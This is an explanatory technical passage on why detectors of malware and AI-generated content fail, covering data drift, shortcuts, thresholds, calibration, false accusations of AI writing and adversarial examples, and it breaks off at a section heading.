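Malware detectors can become less accurate over time. In *Moirae* (2026), a detector trained on Android apps from 2011 to 2016 was 92.5% accurate on apps from 2017 and 61.5% on those from 2021. Android's programming interfaces and software libraries had changed, as had the malware. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports a milder decline in another malware detector, whose F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malware caught, fell from 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months.

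Testers can miss such declines if they split their data into training and test sets at random, because the training set then contains apps as recent as the test apps. *DRMD* (2025) gives three rules for a realistic test: all training samples must be older than the test samples, all test samples must come from the same period, and malware must be as common in the test as in practice.

### Counterexamples and augmentation

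The most direct way to fix a shortcut is to add examples in which the cue and the label disagree. The organisers could add a border to a random half of the training pictures and remove it from the others, regardless of label. The border would then match the label half the time, so its weight would be ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and the detector would have to use the noise pattern. The error rate in use would fall from 50% to 10%. This is a form of augmentation, training on altered copies of the examples with their labels unchanged.

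When Alavi randomised all four marks on the cats and dogs in this way, worst-group accuracy rose from 0% to 70.9%, close to the maximum of about 73% for a network that ignored the marks. He also tried the method on photographs of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto backgrounds that usually matched the type of bird, with a watermark as a second shortcut. Worst-group accuracy on these images rose from 66.5% to 98.2%.

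Removing only some shortcuts can lower accuracy on pictures where the remaining ones are misleading. Randomising the backgrounds lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, because a helpful background no longer offset the watermark. Randomising the watermarks lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy on the worst group still improved in both cases. In a version of the cat and dog test with eight shortcuts, however, randomising four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

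The edits must also leave the relevant part of the picture unchanged. When Alavi randomised only the backgrounds and let 5% of the edits swap in the wrong type of bird without changing the label, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Edits made by an image generator rarely damaged the bird, but most failed to switch the background between land and water, and worst-group accuracy reached only 78.9%.

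The equivalent remedy for new generators is to train detectors on fakes from more sources. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a detector trained on scientific figures from one generator was 97.6% accurate on that generator's figures and 28.4% accurate on another's. After training on both, the best detector averaged 95.6%, but this is weak evidence of how well it would do on a third generator. Cao, Tu and colleagues argue in *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) that the variety of fakes matters more than their number. They alter a generator's internal settings to produce realistic pictures that are hard for the current detector to classify, then train on those. This improved detection of fakes from unseen generators in their tests, but the method is limited to variations that the altered generator can produce.

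### Reweighting and worst-group training

If developers can't make or collect more counterexamples, they can give more weight to the few already in the data. In the tissue images, the common combinations of hospital and diagnosis are 49 times as frequent as the rare ones. Giving each rare image 49 times the weight makes all four groups count equally, so the colour cast no longer predicts the diagnosis in the weighted data.

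Deep feature reweighting, a version that takes less computation, refits only the network's final layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. It relies on the network already computing the right features but giving them too little weight. This was not the case for the cats and dogs, because the original network had never learned to recognise the animals. Even with edited pictures, refitting the final layer brought worst-group accuracy to only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% when Alavi retrained the whole network.

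Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains a network to do better on the group it classifies worst. At each step, the method calculates every group's average penalty, gives more weight to groups with high penalties, and adjusts the network to reduce the weighted total. Jo and colleagues compared Group DRO with other methods on Waterbirds, the standard collection of pictures of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. Their own method, POTER, gives more weight to training pictures that resemble a small set of correctly labelled counterexamples.

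| Method | Pictures that need group labels | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 62.6% | 97.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 83.8% | 89.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Training and validation | 90.2% | 97.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| POTER | Validation | 90.9% | 92.7% |

Most of these gains cost some average accuracy, because the background really does help on the many pictures where it matches the bird.

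Wrong labels can undo Group DRO's gains. Mislabelled pictures tend to have high penalties, so Group DRO concentrates on groups with many wrong labels. With 30% of the training labels wrong, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 52.2%, below that of ordinary training on clean labels, while POTER's fell only to 85.3%.

Small groups are also difficult because a large network can memorise a handful of rare images, after which their penalties are close to zero and extra weight has little effect. Delzer and Bender had only eight training images in each rare group of tissue images. Group DRO raised average accuracy across the four groups from 55.3% to 72.6%, and deep feature reweighting raised it to 63.2%. Deep feature reweighting was at a disadvantage because it works best with images that the network hasn't already seen. The researchers also had only two validation images per rare group,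 too few to choose the best settings reliably.

### When nobody knows the shortcut

Sorting examples into groups requires knowing which cue is the shortcut, and in general the training data alone cannot reveal this. If every genuine photograph had a border and no AI-generated picture did, the data would fit two worlds equally well: one in which borders are reliable and the noise pattern is accidental, and one in which the reverse is true. Alavi notes that earlier work proved that two such worlds can produce identical training data even though a different cue lasts in each. Any method for finding shortcuts therefore needs outside knowledge or an assumption.

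Just Train Twice trains one classifier, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong, on the assumption that a shortcut caused most of those mistakes. This helped on Waterbirds, but worst-group accuracy was only 0.2% on the cats and dogs with four marks, where the worst groups had almost no training examples.

Another approach, spectral relevance analysis, groups images by which parts influenced the classifier's decision, so that a person can check the groups for suspicious patterns. Delzer and Bender found that it worked well when the shortcut was a simple difference in background brightness, but gave no usable groups when the shortcut was a person's gender. In one set of tissue images, it picked out a few with a black bar across them but missed the colour cast.

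Ravuru and Srivastava's automatically discovered patterns did better on online comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless. Many of the patterns were words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientations. Using them to form groups for deep feature reweighting raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, similar to an earlier result of 70.1% with hand-labelled groups, but lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points. The patterns did not include two of the eight identities in the benchmark, "male" and "female", and a short program cannot express a shortcut such as writing style. Correcting for the patterns can also reduce one type of error while increasing the other. When a different training method used these patterns instead of simple word statistics, the classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments that mentioned any of the eight identities, but missed more toxic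 ones.

Some changes to training need no group labels. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues found that larger training steps made networks rely less on shortcuts across many datasets. They mostly studied cases in which the genuine cue was perfectly reliable in training but the shortcut sometimes failed, so these counterexamples could correct the network. Larger steps can't help if the training data contain no counterexamples.

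### Monitoring and retraining

No training set covers every future change, so the people who run a detector also have to monitor its performance. The easiest way is to track its scores and the share of inputs it flags, but a change in these can have more than one explanation. The competition's detector normally flags 125 of 1,000 entries. If a new generator produced half of the 100 AI-generated entries, and the detector caught only 20% of the new generator's entries, it would flag 95 in total. It would also flag 95 if the number of AI-generated entries fell to 60 and nothing else changed.

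To tell these cases apart, the organisers need correct labels for some of the entries that passed. Of the 905 passed entries, 50 are AI-generated in the first case and 12 in the second. A random sample of 200 passed entries would contain about 11 AI-generated entries in the first case and about 3 in the second, but the organisers could count them only if somebody could recognise them. Checking only the flagged entries, or waiting for complaints, would mainly reveal false alarms, because entrants whose AI-generated work passed have no reason to complain.

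Labelled data from successive periods can also show whether cues remain reliable. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) tests whether features that indicated malware in the training data still do so in the next month's or quarter's samples. If the new samples chosen for retraining are useful, the share of features that keep their link to malware or to harmless software should rise. However, *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out that the creation date of malware is generally unknown, which makes it difficult to put samples in date order.

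Between updates, a detector can leave low-confidence cases for a person to decide. This doesn't catch confident mistakes, which a shortcut can cause as easily as a genuine cue can.

Retraining on recent samples helps for a while. *MARD* (2026) tested an Android malware detector that was updated incrementally. The detector's F1 score stayed at about 90% from 2017 to 2019 but fell to 71% in 2021. *Moirae* avoids retraining by having AI agents examine what each app does, and its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% from 2017 to 2021. Comparing it with detectors trained on apps from before 2017 may overstate its advantage, because the agents' underlying models could have learned from later material. *Moirae* also caught only about 77% of the malware from 2021, because some malicious behaviour appears only under particular conditions and did not occur while the agents were watching.

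## Thresholds, rare cases and the balance between false alarms and misses

Better training data and regular retraining improve the scores a detector gives its inputs. But somebody still has to choose the threshold, which determines how the remaining errors divide between false alarms and misses.

### Exchanging one error for the other

The detector in the earlier example receives one measurement per picture, with genuine pictures centred at −1 and AI-generated ones at +1. With the threshold at 0, both error rates are 15.9%. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts false alarms to 2.3% but increases misses to 50%. Lowering it to −1 increases false alarms to 50% and cuts misses to 2.3%. Raising the threshold only removes flags, so it can't catch AI-generated pictures that the detector previously missed.

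Only a better score reduces both errors. If the centres were at −2 and +2, both error rates would be 2.3% at a threshold of 0. The original detector can match that false alarm rate only by missing half of the AI-generated pictures.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one point for each threshold a detector could use, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate (the share of inputs deserving a flag that get one) on the vertical axis. The original detector's curve passes through (2.3%, 50%), (15.9%, 84.1%) and (50%, 97.7%). It runs from the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. Changing the threshold moves the detector along this curve. Random scores give a straight diagonal between the two corners, and better scores bend the curve towards the top left.

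The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen AI-generated picture scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. It is 92.1% for the original detector and 99.8% for the one with centres at −2 and +2. AUROC covers every threshold, including those with far more false alarms than anyone would accept, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless to someone who needs very few false alarms.

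### Choosing a threshold by cost

Suppose a school wants to know whether to flag an essay that has probability p of being machine-written. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose correct verdicts cost nothing. A flag is wrong with probability 1 − p, so flagging costs (1 − p)C_FP on average. Passing the essay costs pC_FN on average. Flagging is cheaper when pC_FN is greater than (1 − p)C_FP, which rearranges to

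p > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false accusation is 20 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95. If the users of a network detector consider a missed break-in 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01.

Deriving the formula is easier than estimating the harm from each kind of error. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) quotes the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, as saying that a false positive can lose an author a contract and a reputation, while a miss can lose authors and publishers their readers' trust. These harms fall on different people, and the editor who chooses the threshold does not bear the writer's loss.

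### When the flagged class is rare

Suppose the school runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 95% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. As in the photography competition, the detector's precision depends on the base rate.

| | 5% machine-written | 0.5% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written essays | 500 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 475 | 47.5 |
| Human essays | 9,500 | 9,950 |
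| False alarms | 95 | 99.5 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 83% | 32% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, but there are far fewer machine-written essays to catch. A flag multiplies the odds that an essay is machine-written by 95, which is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. Odds of 1 to 19 become 5 to 1, while odds of 1 to 199 become only about 1 to 2.

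For 95% of flags to be right at the lower base rate, with the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.025%, or one human essay in 4,000. Such a low rate is hard to verify. If a detector flags none of n independent human texts, we can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below about 3/n. A school would therefore have to test the detector on about 12,000 human essays, with no false alarms, to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.025%.

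### AI-text detectors under a cap

Among commercial AI-text detectors, GPTZero relies on how surprising a text's word choices are and how much that surprise varies, whereas Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers trained on human and AI writing, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. All three score each text, but their scales are not comparable.

To compare the detectors fairly, Jabarian and Imas (2025) proposed a policy cap in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. The user sets the highest acceptable false positive rate, and each detector gets the threshold that catches the most AI text within that limit. They tested the three commercial detectors and an older open-source one, based on the language network RoBERTa, on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on counterparts to each passage written by four language models. The human passages included news articles,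 blogs, novels, reviews and résumés. The table gives the range of miss rates across the four models.

| Detector | Misses with a 0.5% cap | Misses with a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23.0% | 0.4–13.7% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Only Pangram met the 0.5% cap on false alarms and still caught nearly all of the AI text. GPTZero missed all of it under that cap, although its AUROC was at least 0.96 in every genre. It wrongly flagged about 14 human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and so many of these scored as high as any AI passage that it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. A 1% cap allowed those 14 errors, and GPTZero then did better than Originality.ai on text from all but one model.

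These results somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same passages that they used to count misses. A 0.5% cap on false alarms allows only about ten in 1,992 passages, so a few unusual texts can change whether a detector meets it.

Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors, using their default verdicts on 495 human-written passages from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), 16 of them fiction. In the earlier test, Originality.ai had raised fewer false alarms than GPTZero at a threshold of 0.5, so even the ranking of detectors can change from one test to the next.

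All three detectors missed at most 1% of AI passages generated from a simple prompt. When Epoch AI gave the language models five passages by a particular author to imitate, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations, and 24% to 29% of those in scientific writing.

### Recent writing and AI editing

The tests so far used texts written entirely by humans or entirely by machines. Many real texts are a mix, as when a researcher writes an abstract and asks a language model to improve the prose. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half dated from 2013 to 2015, before modern language models, and the rest from 2023 to 2025. They also had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, rewrite each abstract. For one version, they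 gave the model only the abstract.

Neither detector flagged any of the older originals. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the recent ones and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, but nobody knows how many of those authors had used AI, so these are not false positive rates. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of recent theology abstracts. It flagged none of the older theology abstracts, so the field's style alone is unlikely to explain this gap. Theologians may have used AI more often, or academic prose may have changed in a way that raises scores.

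After the light rewrite, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. These flags are correct if a journal bans all AI-generated wording, but they are false alarms if it allows authors to polish their prose with AI. The detectors responded to the model's wording, which is evidence that a model was used on the text but not of who did the research or the thinking. Karr and colleagues' instructions let the model do more than correct grammar, so the results may overstate the risk to someone who uses AI only to fix mistakes.

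Authors who disguise AI text can be flagged less often than those who use AI openly. Karr and colleagues ran the rewrites, including abstracts that Gemini had written from scratch, through a "humanizer", a program that rewords text to evade detectors. Each commercial detector then classified over 96% of the results as human. But an earlier version of Pangram missed at most 5% of humanized texts in any genre when Jabarian and Imas tested it with a different humanizer.

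Detectors that report a percentage of AI text have a related problem. Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* (2026) describes a test in which Lucky Atamhenwan submitted 81 essays with varying amounts of AI text to Turnitin. The results suggested that Turnitin may overstate light use of AI and understate heavy use.

### Writers who say they were wrongly accused

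Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter whom NPR interviewed in October 2026, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it as AI-written. She says she wrote it all herself. The client hired someone else, but told NPR that the choice was based on experience and fit. McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping this will make her writing look human.

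The science writer Janelle Shane had a clearer case in late 2022, when she tested excerpts from her own 2019 book and one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a passage was machine-generated. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave NPR a possible explanation. Many detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, and text from the model's own training data is unusually predictable to it. Training data can't explain the flags on McGraw's unpublished sample, but her style might.

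Such cases show the harm a false alarm can do, but not how often false alarms happen. They can occur even at the low false positive rates found in the tests. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector that checks a million human texts will wrongly flag about a thousand.

### Non-native English

In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported that AI-text detectors flagged English texts by non-native speakers more often than texts by native speakers. One explanation was that a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences make a text more predictable. The study tested detectors available at the time, and the two groups' texts may also have differed in other ways, such as topic, that could explain the result.

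Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided the second problem by comparing two versions of the same document. They collected 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, each before and after correction by a professional native-speaking editor, and ran 13 openly available detectors. On documents from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence, false positive rates for the unedited versions ranged from 0.0% for the detector Binoculars to 100% for a simple measure of how highly a language model ranks each word.

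Editing lowered the rate for a detector called MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%, which suggests that non-native style isn't what triggers every detector. More heavily edited documents tended to shift more in score. Some detectors therefore flag unpolished English more often, some flag polished English more often, and a few rarely flag either.

The highest rates may partly reflect default thresholds that do not suit academic prose, but testing only human texts can't show whether a different threshold would separate them from AI writing. Park and colleagues also left out the commercial detectors that schools and publishers often use. HEPI, a British think tank on higher education, maintains in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* that false alarms are still worst for students who learned English later. That may be true of some products, but Binoculars raised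 almost no false alarms on non-native academic writing.

### Why the studies disagree

The same two detectors can appear nearly flawless or highly unreliable, depending on the texts. The table gives the share of texts that each detector flagged at a threshold of 0.5 or, for Epoch AI, at the default setting.

| Texts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human passages from before 2020 (Jabarian and Imas) | 0% | 0.7% |
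| Human passages from before 2022 (Epoch AI) | 0% | 0% |
| Abstracts from 2013–15 (Karr and colleagues) | 0% | 0% |
| Abstracts from 2023–25, AI use unknown (Karr and colleagues) | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Abstracts from 2013–15 after a light AI rewrite (Karr and colleagues) | 64.4% | 37.6% |

The first three rows agree well. Both detectors raise few false alarms on human prose from before ChatGPT, but the samples are too small to rule out a true rate of 0.15% in Pangram's best case, or about 1% for the 306 older abstracts. The large numbers come from texts that an AI had edited or might have edited, and researchers disagree about what counts as an error on such texts.

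Differences in threshold explain less of the disagreement between these studies. Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of the recent abstracts it flagged only from 15.8% to 14.9%. Thresholds matter more for the open detectors, which Park and colleagues ran at settings not adjusted for academic writing. Results can also depend on what counts as a flag. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return "Mixed", which Epoch AI counted as a miss when the text was wholly AI-written. Counting it as a detection would have lowered Pangram's miss rate on imitated styles from 10.1% to 6.1%.

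These tests suggest that the best commercial detectors can recognise unaltered AI prose and rarely flag purely human prose of the kinds tested. The detectors are much less useful for deciding whether someone broke a rule that permits some AI help. A 2026 University of Florida study was harsher, calling commercial detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts."

### Calibration

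The cost rule requires a probability, but a detector's score may not be one. On restaurant reviews, Jabarian and Imas found that the threshold that gave the largest gap between detection rate and false positive rate was 0.002 for Pangram and 0.95 for GPTZero. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean the same thing for both detectors.

Calibration converts scores into probabilities. The simplest method is to run the detector on texts of known origin, group the texts by score, and replace each score with the share of AI-written texts in its group. If 300 of 400 texts with scores around 0.95 are AI-written, a score of 0.95 becomes a probability of 0.75. A school that considers a false accusation 20 times as bad as a miss should pass those texts despite their high scores. Other methods fit a smooth curve to avoid sudden jumps between groups.

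Calibration leaves the ranking of texts almost unchanged as long as higher scores still mean higher probabilities, so it can't improve the ROC curve. A probability that is right on average can be wrong for one group, such as theology abstracts, and correcting this requires enough labelled texts from that group.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose half of the texts used for calibration were machine-written, and a particular text gets a calibrated probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. In a class where only 5% of essays are machine-written, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of even, so the same evidence gives even odds, or a probability of 50%. If only 0.5% are machine-written, the probability is about 9%. This correction is easy to calculate, but few schools know their base rate. New language models and detector updates can also make a calibration out of date. The University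 of Kentucky warns that how well detectors work often changes in less than a semester.

### Abstention and human review

A detector can also abstain and leave uncertain cases to a person, which adds a third option to the rule of minimizing expected loss. Suppose a miss counts as a loss of 1, a false accusation as 20 and a review as 0.5, and the reviewer is always right. If p is the probability that an essay is AI-written, passing it has an expected loss of p and flagging it has an expected loss of 20(1 − p). Review therefore has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.5 and 0.975. This range would be narrower if review carried a greater loss or the reviewer were less accurate.

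Abstention prevents errors only if doubtful texts get middling scores, and they often don't. In Karr and colleagues' test, fewer than 1% of the recent abstracts had Pangram scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so abstaining in that range would have spared very few authors. The 14 or so human passages that GPTZero wrongly flagged in Jabarian and Imas's test all scored at least 0.9.

When a false accusation would be serious, a person can review every flag, whatever its score. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of correct flags and 10% of false alarms, and the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the detector's. In the school where 0.5% of essays are machine-written, about 43 correct flags and 10 false alarms would remain, raising the share of flags that are right from 32% to 81%. The detection rate would fall from 95% to about 86%, because the reviewer would also clear some machine-written essays. Reviewing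 flags can't recover machine-written essays that the detector missed.

This calculation fails if the reviewer relies on the same cues as the detector or trusts the score. Rereading a suspicious essay for em dashes and stock phrases adds little new evidence. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and disclosed AI use, and asking authors to explain their work. This evidence is largely independent of the final wording, but gathering it takes time, and honest writers may not have kept their drafts.

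Reviewers can also reduce the harm from the errors that remain. Neil Clarke, editor of the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, does not screen manuscripts with detectors, but told NPR that some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He thinks a suspicious submission should lead to a rejection, not an accusation. A wrongly rejected writer still loses a sale, but can send the story to another magazine without being publicly accused of cheating.

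## Why a small deliberate change can flip a verdict

The errors described so far happen without anyone trying to fool the detector. An attacker can often fool it by changing every brightness value in a picture by 2% or less, which few people would notice, but random noise of the same size has almost no effect. Researchers have offered three main explanations. The oldest is that many tiny effects add up. A later one concerns the patterns that classifiers learn, and the most recent concerns how networks store those patterns.

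### How tiny changes add up

Consider a detector that multiplies each of the 10,000 brightness values in a small grey picture by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and flags the picture if the raw score is above 0. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An AI-generated picture gets a raw score of +1, which the sigmoid turns into 0.73. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so the total fall is

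10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.0.

The score drops from +1 to −1, which the sigmoid converts to 0.27, so the detector passes the picture. Reversing every change would instead raise the score by 2.0. A change of 0.02 is about five levels on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255.

If each pixel became 0.02 brighter or darker at random, about half the changes would raise the score and half would lower it, so their effects would mostly cancel. The typical size of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so the score would typically move by only about 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02. Reaching the threshold would take a move 50 times as large, which practically never happens by chance.

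If a detector computes a weighted sum, an attacker can shift its score by at most the perturbation budget times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 0.02 × 100 = 2.0. The smallest change per pixel that reaches the threshold is the raw score divided by the same sum, or 1/100 = 0.01. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) doubles this change in its formula for an adversarial example, which reverses the sign of the score and keeps its size the same. A small change is enough whenever the score is small compared with the sum of the absolute weights.

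*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too close to linear. Earlier explanations had blamed overfitting or the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. The paper's simplest evidence comes from a classifier with no hidden layers, which used a single weighted sum to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing every pixel by 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. A change that large is visible, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white.

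Engineers build deep networks largely from parts that behave like weighted sums, because such parts are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated each network as linear around each picture. They computed the gradient once and moved every pixel by the full budget in the direction that increased the penalty. With a budget of 0.25, this single step made a network with hidden layers misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. As they increased the step size, the network's raw scores changed along nearly straight segments, as the linear explanation predicts. They also tried a less linear kind of network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. However, such networks generalise poorly to new pictures.

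*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) says that the linear explanation was generally accepted by 2016, and proposes an alternative based on the angle of the decision boundary. One difficulty with the linear explanation is that extra pixels don't necessarily help the attacker. They increase the total effect of the attack, but they may also increase the scores of ordinary pictures. If both grow in proportion, the change needed per pixel stays the same. The arithmetic therefore doesn't explain why an ordinary picture's score is so small compared with the sum of the weights, which depends on what the classifier has learned.

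### Real patterns that are easy to erase

Suppose the image generator leaves a faint pattern. AI-generated pictures are on average 0.01 brighter than the midpoint between AI-generated pictures and genuine photographs at every pixel with a positive weight, and 0.01 darker at every pixel with a negative weight. Genuine photographs differ from the midpoint by the same average amounts in the opposite directions. If the constant is set so that the midpoint scores 0, the average AI-generated picture scores 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = +1, and the average genuine photograph scores −1.

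Individual pixels vary far more than this, say with a standard deviation of 0.25. But if they vary independently, their combined effect on the score has a standard deviation of only 0.01 × 0.25 × 100 = 0.25. The detector misclassifies a picture only if its score falls four standard deviations from its average, which happens about once in 30,000 pictures. With 100 pixels instead of 10,000, the detector would be wrong about 34% of the time. Having many pixels makes a faint pattern reliable enough to be worth learning. However many pixels there are, an attacker can replace the average AI-generated pattern with the average genuine one by changing each pixel by 0.02. Neighbouring pixels in real pictures are not independent, so real patterns would be less tidy.

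Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that classifiers rely on many such patterns, which they called non-robust features. They label the two classes +1 and −1, and call a feature useful if its value multiplied by the label is positive on average. A useful feature is non-robust, or fragile, if that average is no longer positive after the attacker's worst change within the budget. In the example, the average is +1 before the attack and −1 after it. A fragile feature is not necessarily a shortcut, because a generator's trace could be sound evidence in every collection of pictures and still be easy to erase.

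To test whether fragile features are useful on their own, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing else agreed with the labels:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training image, they picked a class at random and changed the image slightly until the classifier gave that answer. A photograph of a dog might now get the answer "cat", though it still looked like a dog.
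3. They relabelled the image with the classifier's new answer, so that to a person the training set appeared to be full of wrong labels.
4. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new classifier was right on 63.3% of the test photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Dogs were not reliably labeled "dog" in its training set, so it must have learned from the small changes.

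In a stricter version, the new class depended on the old one, so every dog might become a "frog". A classifier that learned what dogs look like would then call real dogs frogs and do worse than guessing. The new classifier was still right on 43.7% of the test photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions and got 62.0% on the first and 33.4% on the stricter one.

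The method also works on medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe et al., 2026) applied it to five collections, changing each value by at most 4/255. A pneumonia detector that learned only from the fragile features reached a balanced accuracy of 81.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier of tissue images reached 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing. Training networks to resist attack lowered their balanced accuracy on ordinary test images by 2 to 12 percentage points, but they did better on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images in four of the five collections. Fragile features can therefore improve a detector's test results while making it less reliable on poor-quality images.

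Fragile features can cause errors even on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images that attack-resistant networks classify more accurately than standard ones do, and attributes the difference to fragile features that point to the wrong class.

### Objections to the fragile-feature account

People may be able to perceive some of these features. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) argues that the changes contain patterns people can recognise, and that classifiers in the relabelling experiment may have learned from those patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people shown images made with two attack methods matched the machine's labels well above chance. This evidence doesn't challenge the claim that small changes can alter the features.

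*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) makes a different objection, arguing that fragile features help only in ordinary training with labels. If they were real properties of the pictures, they should also help networks that learn in other ways, for instance without labels. Fragile features could still explain errors in detectors, since most detectors learn from labelled examples, but calling them "real" would then mean only that they are useful for one kind of training.

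Some adversarial examples appear not to use fragile features at all. Crawford and colleagues call these bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. To find them, they trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights. They counted an altered image as a bug if it fooled the original network but changed the copies' average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference in output between real images of the two classes. With a budget of 1/255, about 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network met this test. The share fell to 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The fragile-feature account therefore fits most attacks with the usual larger budgets, but many of the smallest successful changes need another explanation.

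This test assumes that the copies have learned the same features, which may not be true for every type of network. But an independent check supports it. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples designed not to affect the copies, and repeated the relabelling experiment with them. The new classifiers classified only 11.3% and 7.8% of the test photographs correctly, no better than guessing, so these changes contained almost nothing useful to learn.

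Removing fragile features from the training data is also difficult. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each training image so that it kept mainly the features used by an attack-resistant network. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images had some resistance to attack. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, such a classifier was right on 42.2% of images under attack with a budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary one. At 8/255, however, it was right on only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on attacked images. They found that fragile features had reappeared, apparently because a network can build a sturdy feature out of many fragile ones. A feature's fragility may therefore depend on how the network computes it as well as on the data.

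### Superposition and interference

A layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers think networks represent each feature, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in that space. To read a feature, the network measures how far the arrow extends in the feature's direction. A space with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If the network stores 100 features there, some directions must overlap, and activating one feature then slightly changes the readings of others. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition, and the unwanted effect on other readings is called interference.

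If a_i is the strength of feature i, the reading of feature j is

a_j + the sum of a_i × (overlap of i and j) over all other features i.

The overlap between two directions is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. Suppose "fur" overlaps with 50 other features, by 0.1 or −0.1 each, and the network ignores any fur reading of 0.3 or less. An ordinary picture contains only a few of the 50. Even three at full strength add at most 0.3 to the reading, which the network ignores. An attacker can change all 50 by 0.1 each, raising those with a positive overlap and lowering the rest. Together, these changes add 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading, so the network detects fur in a picture that has none.

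This is the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation, applied inside the network. Superposition adds an explanation for why so many apparently unrelated features influence a verdict.

### Evidence from toy models

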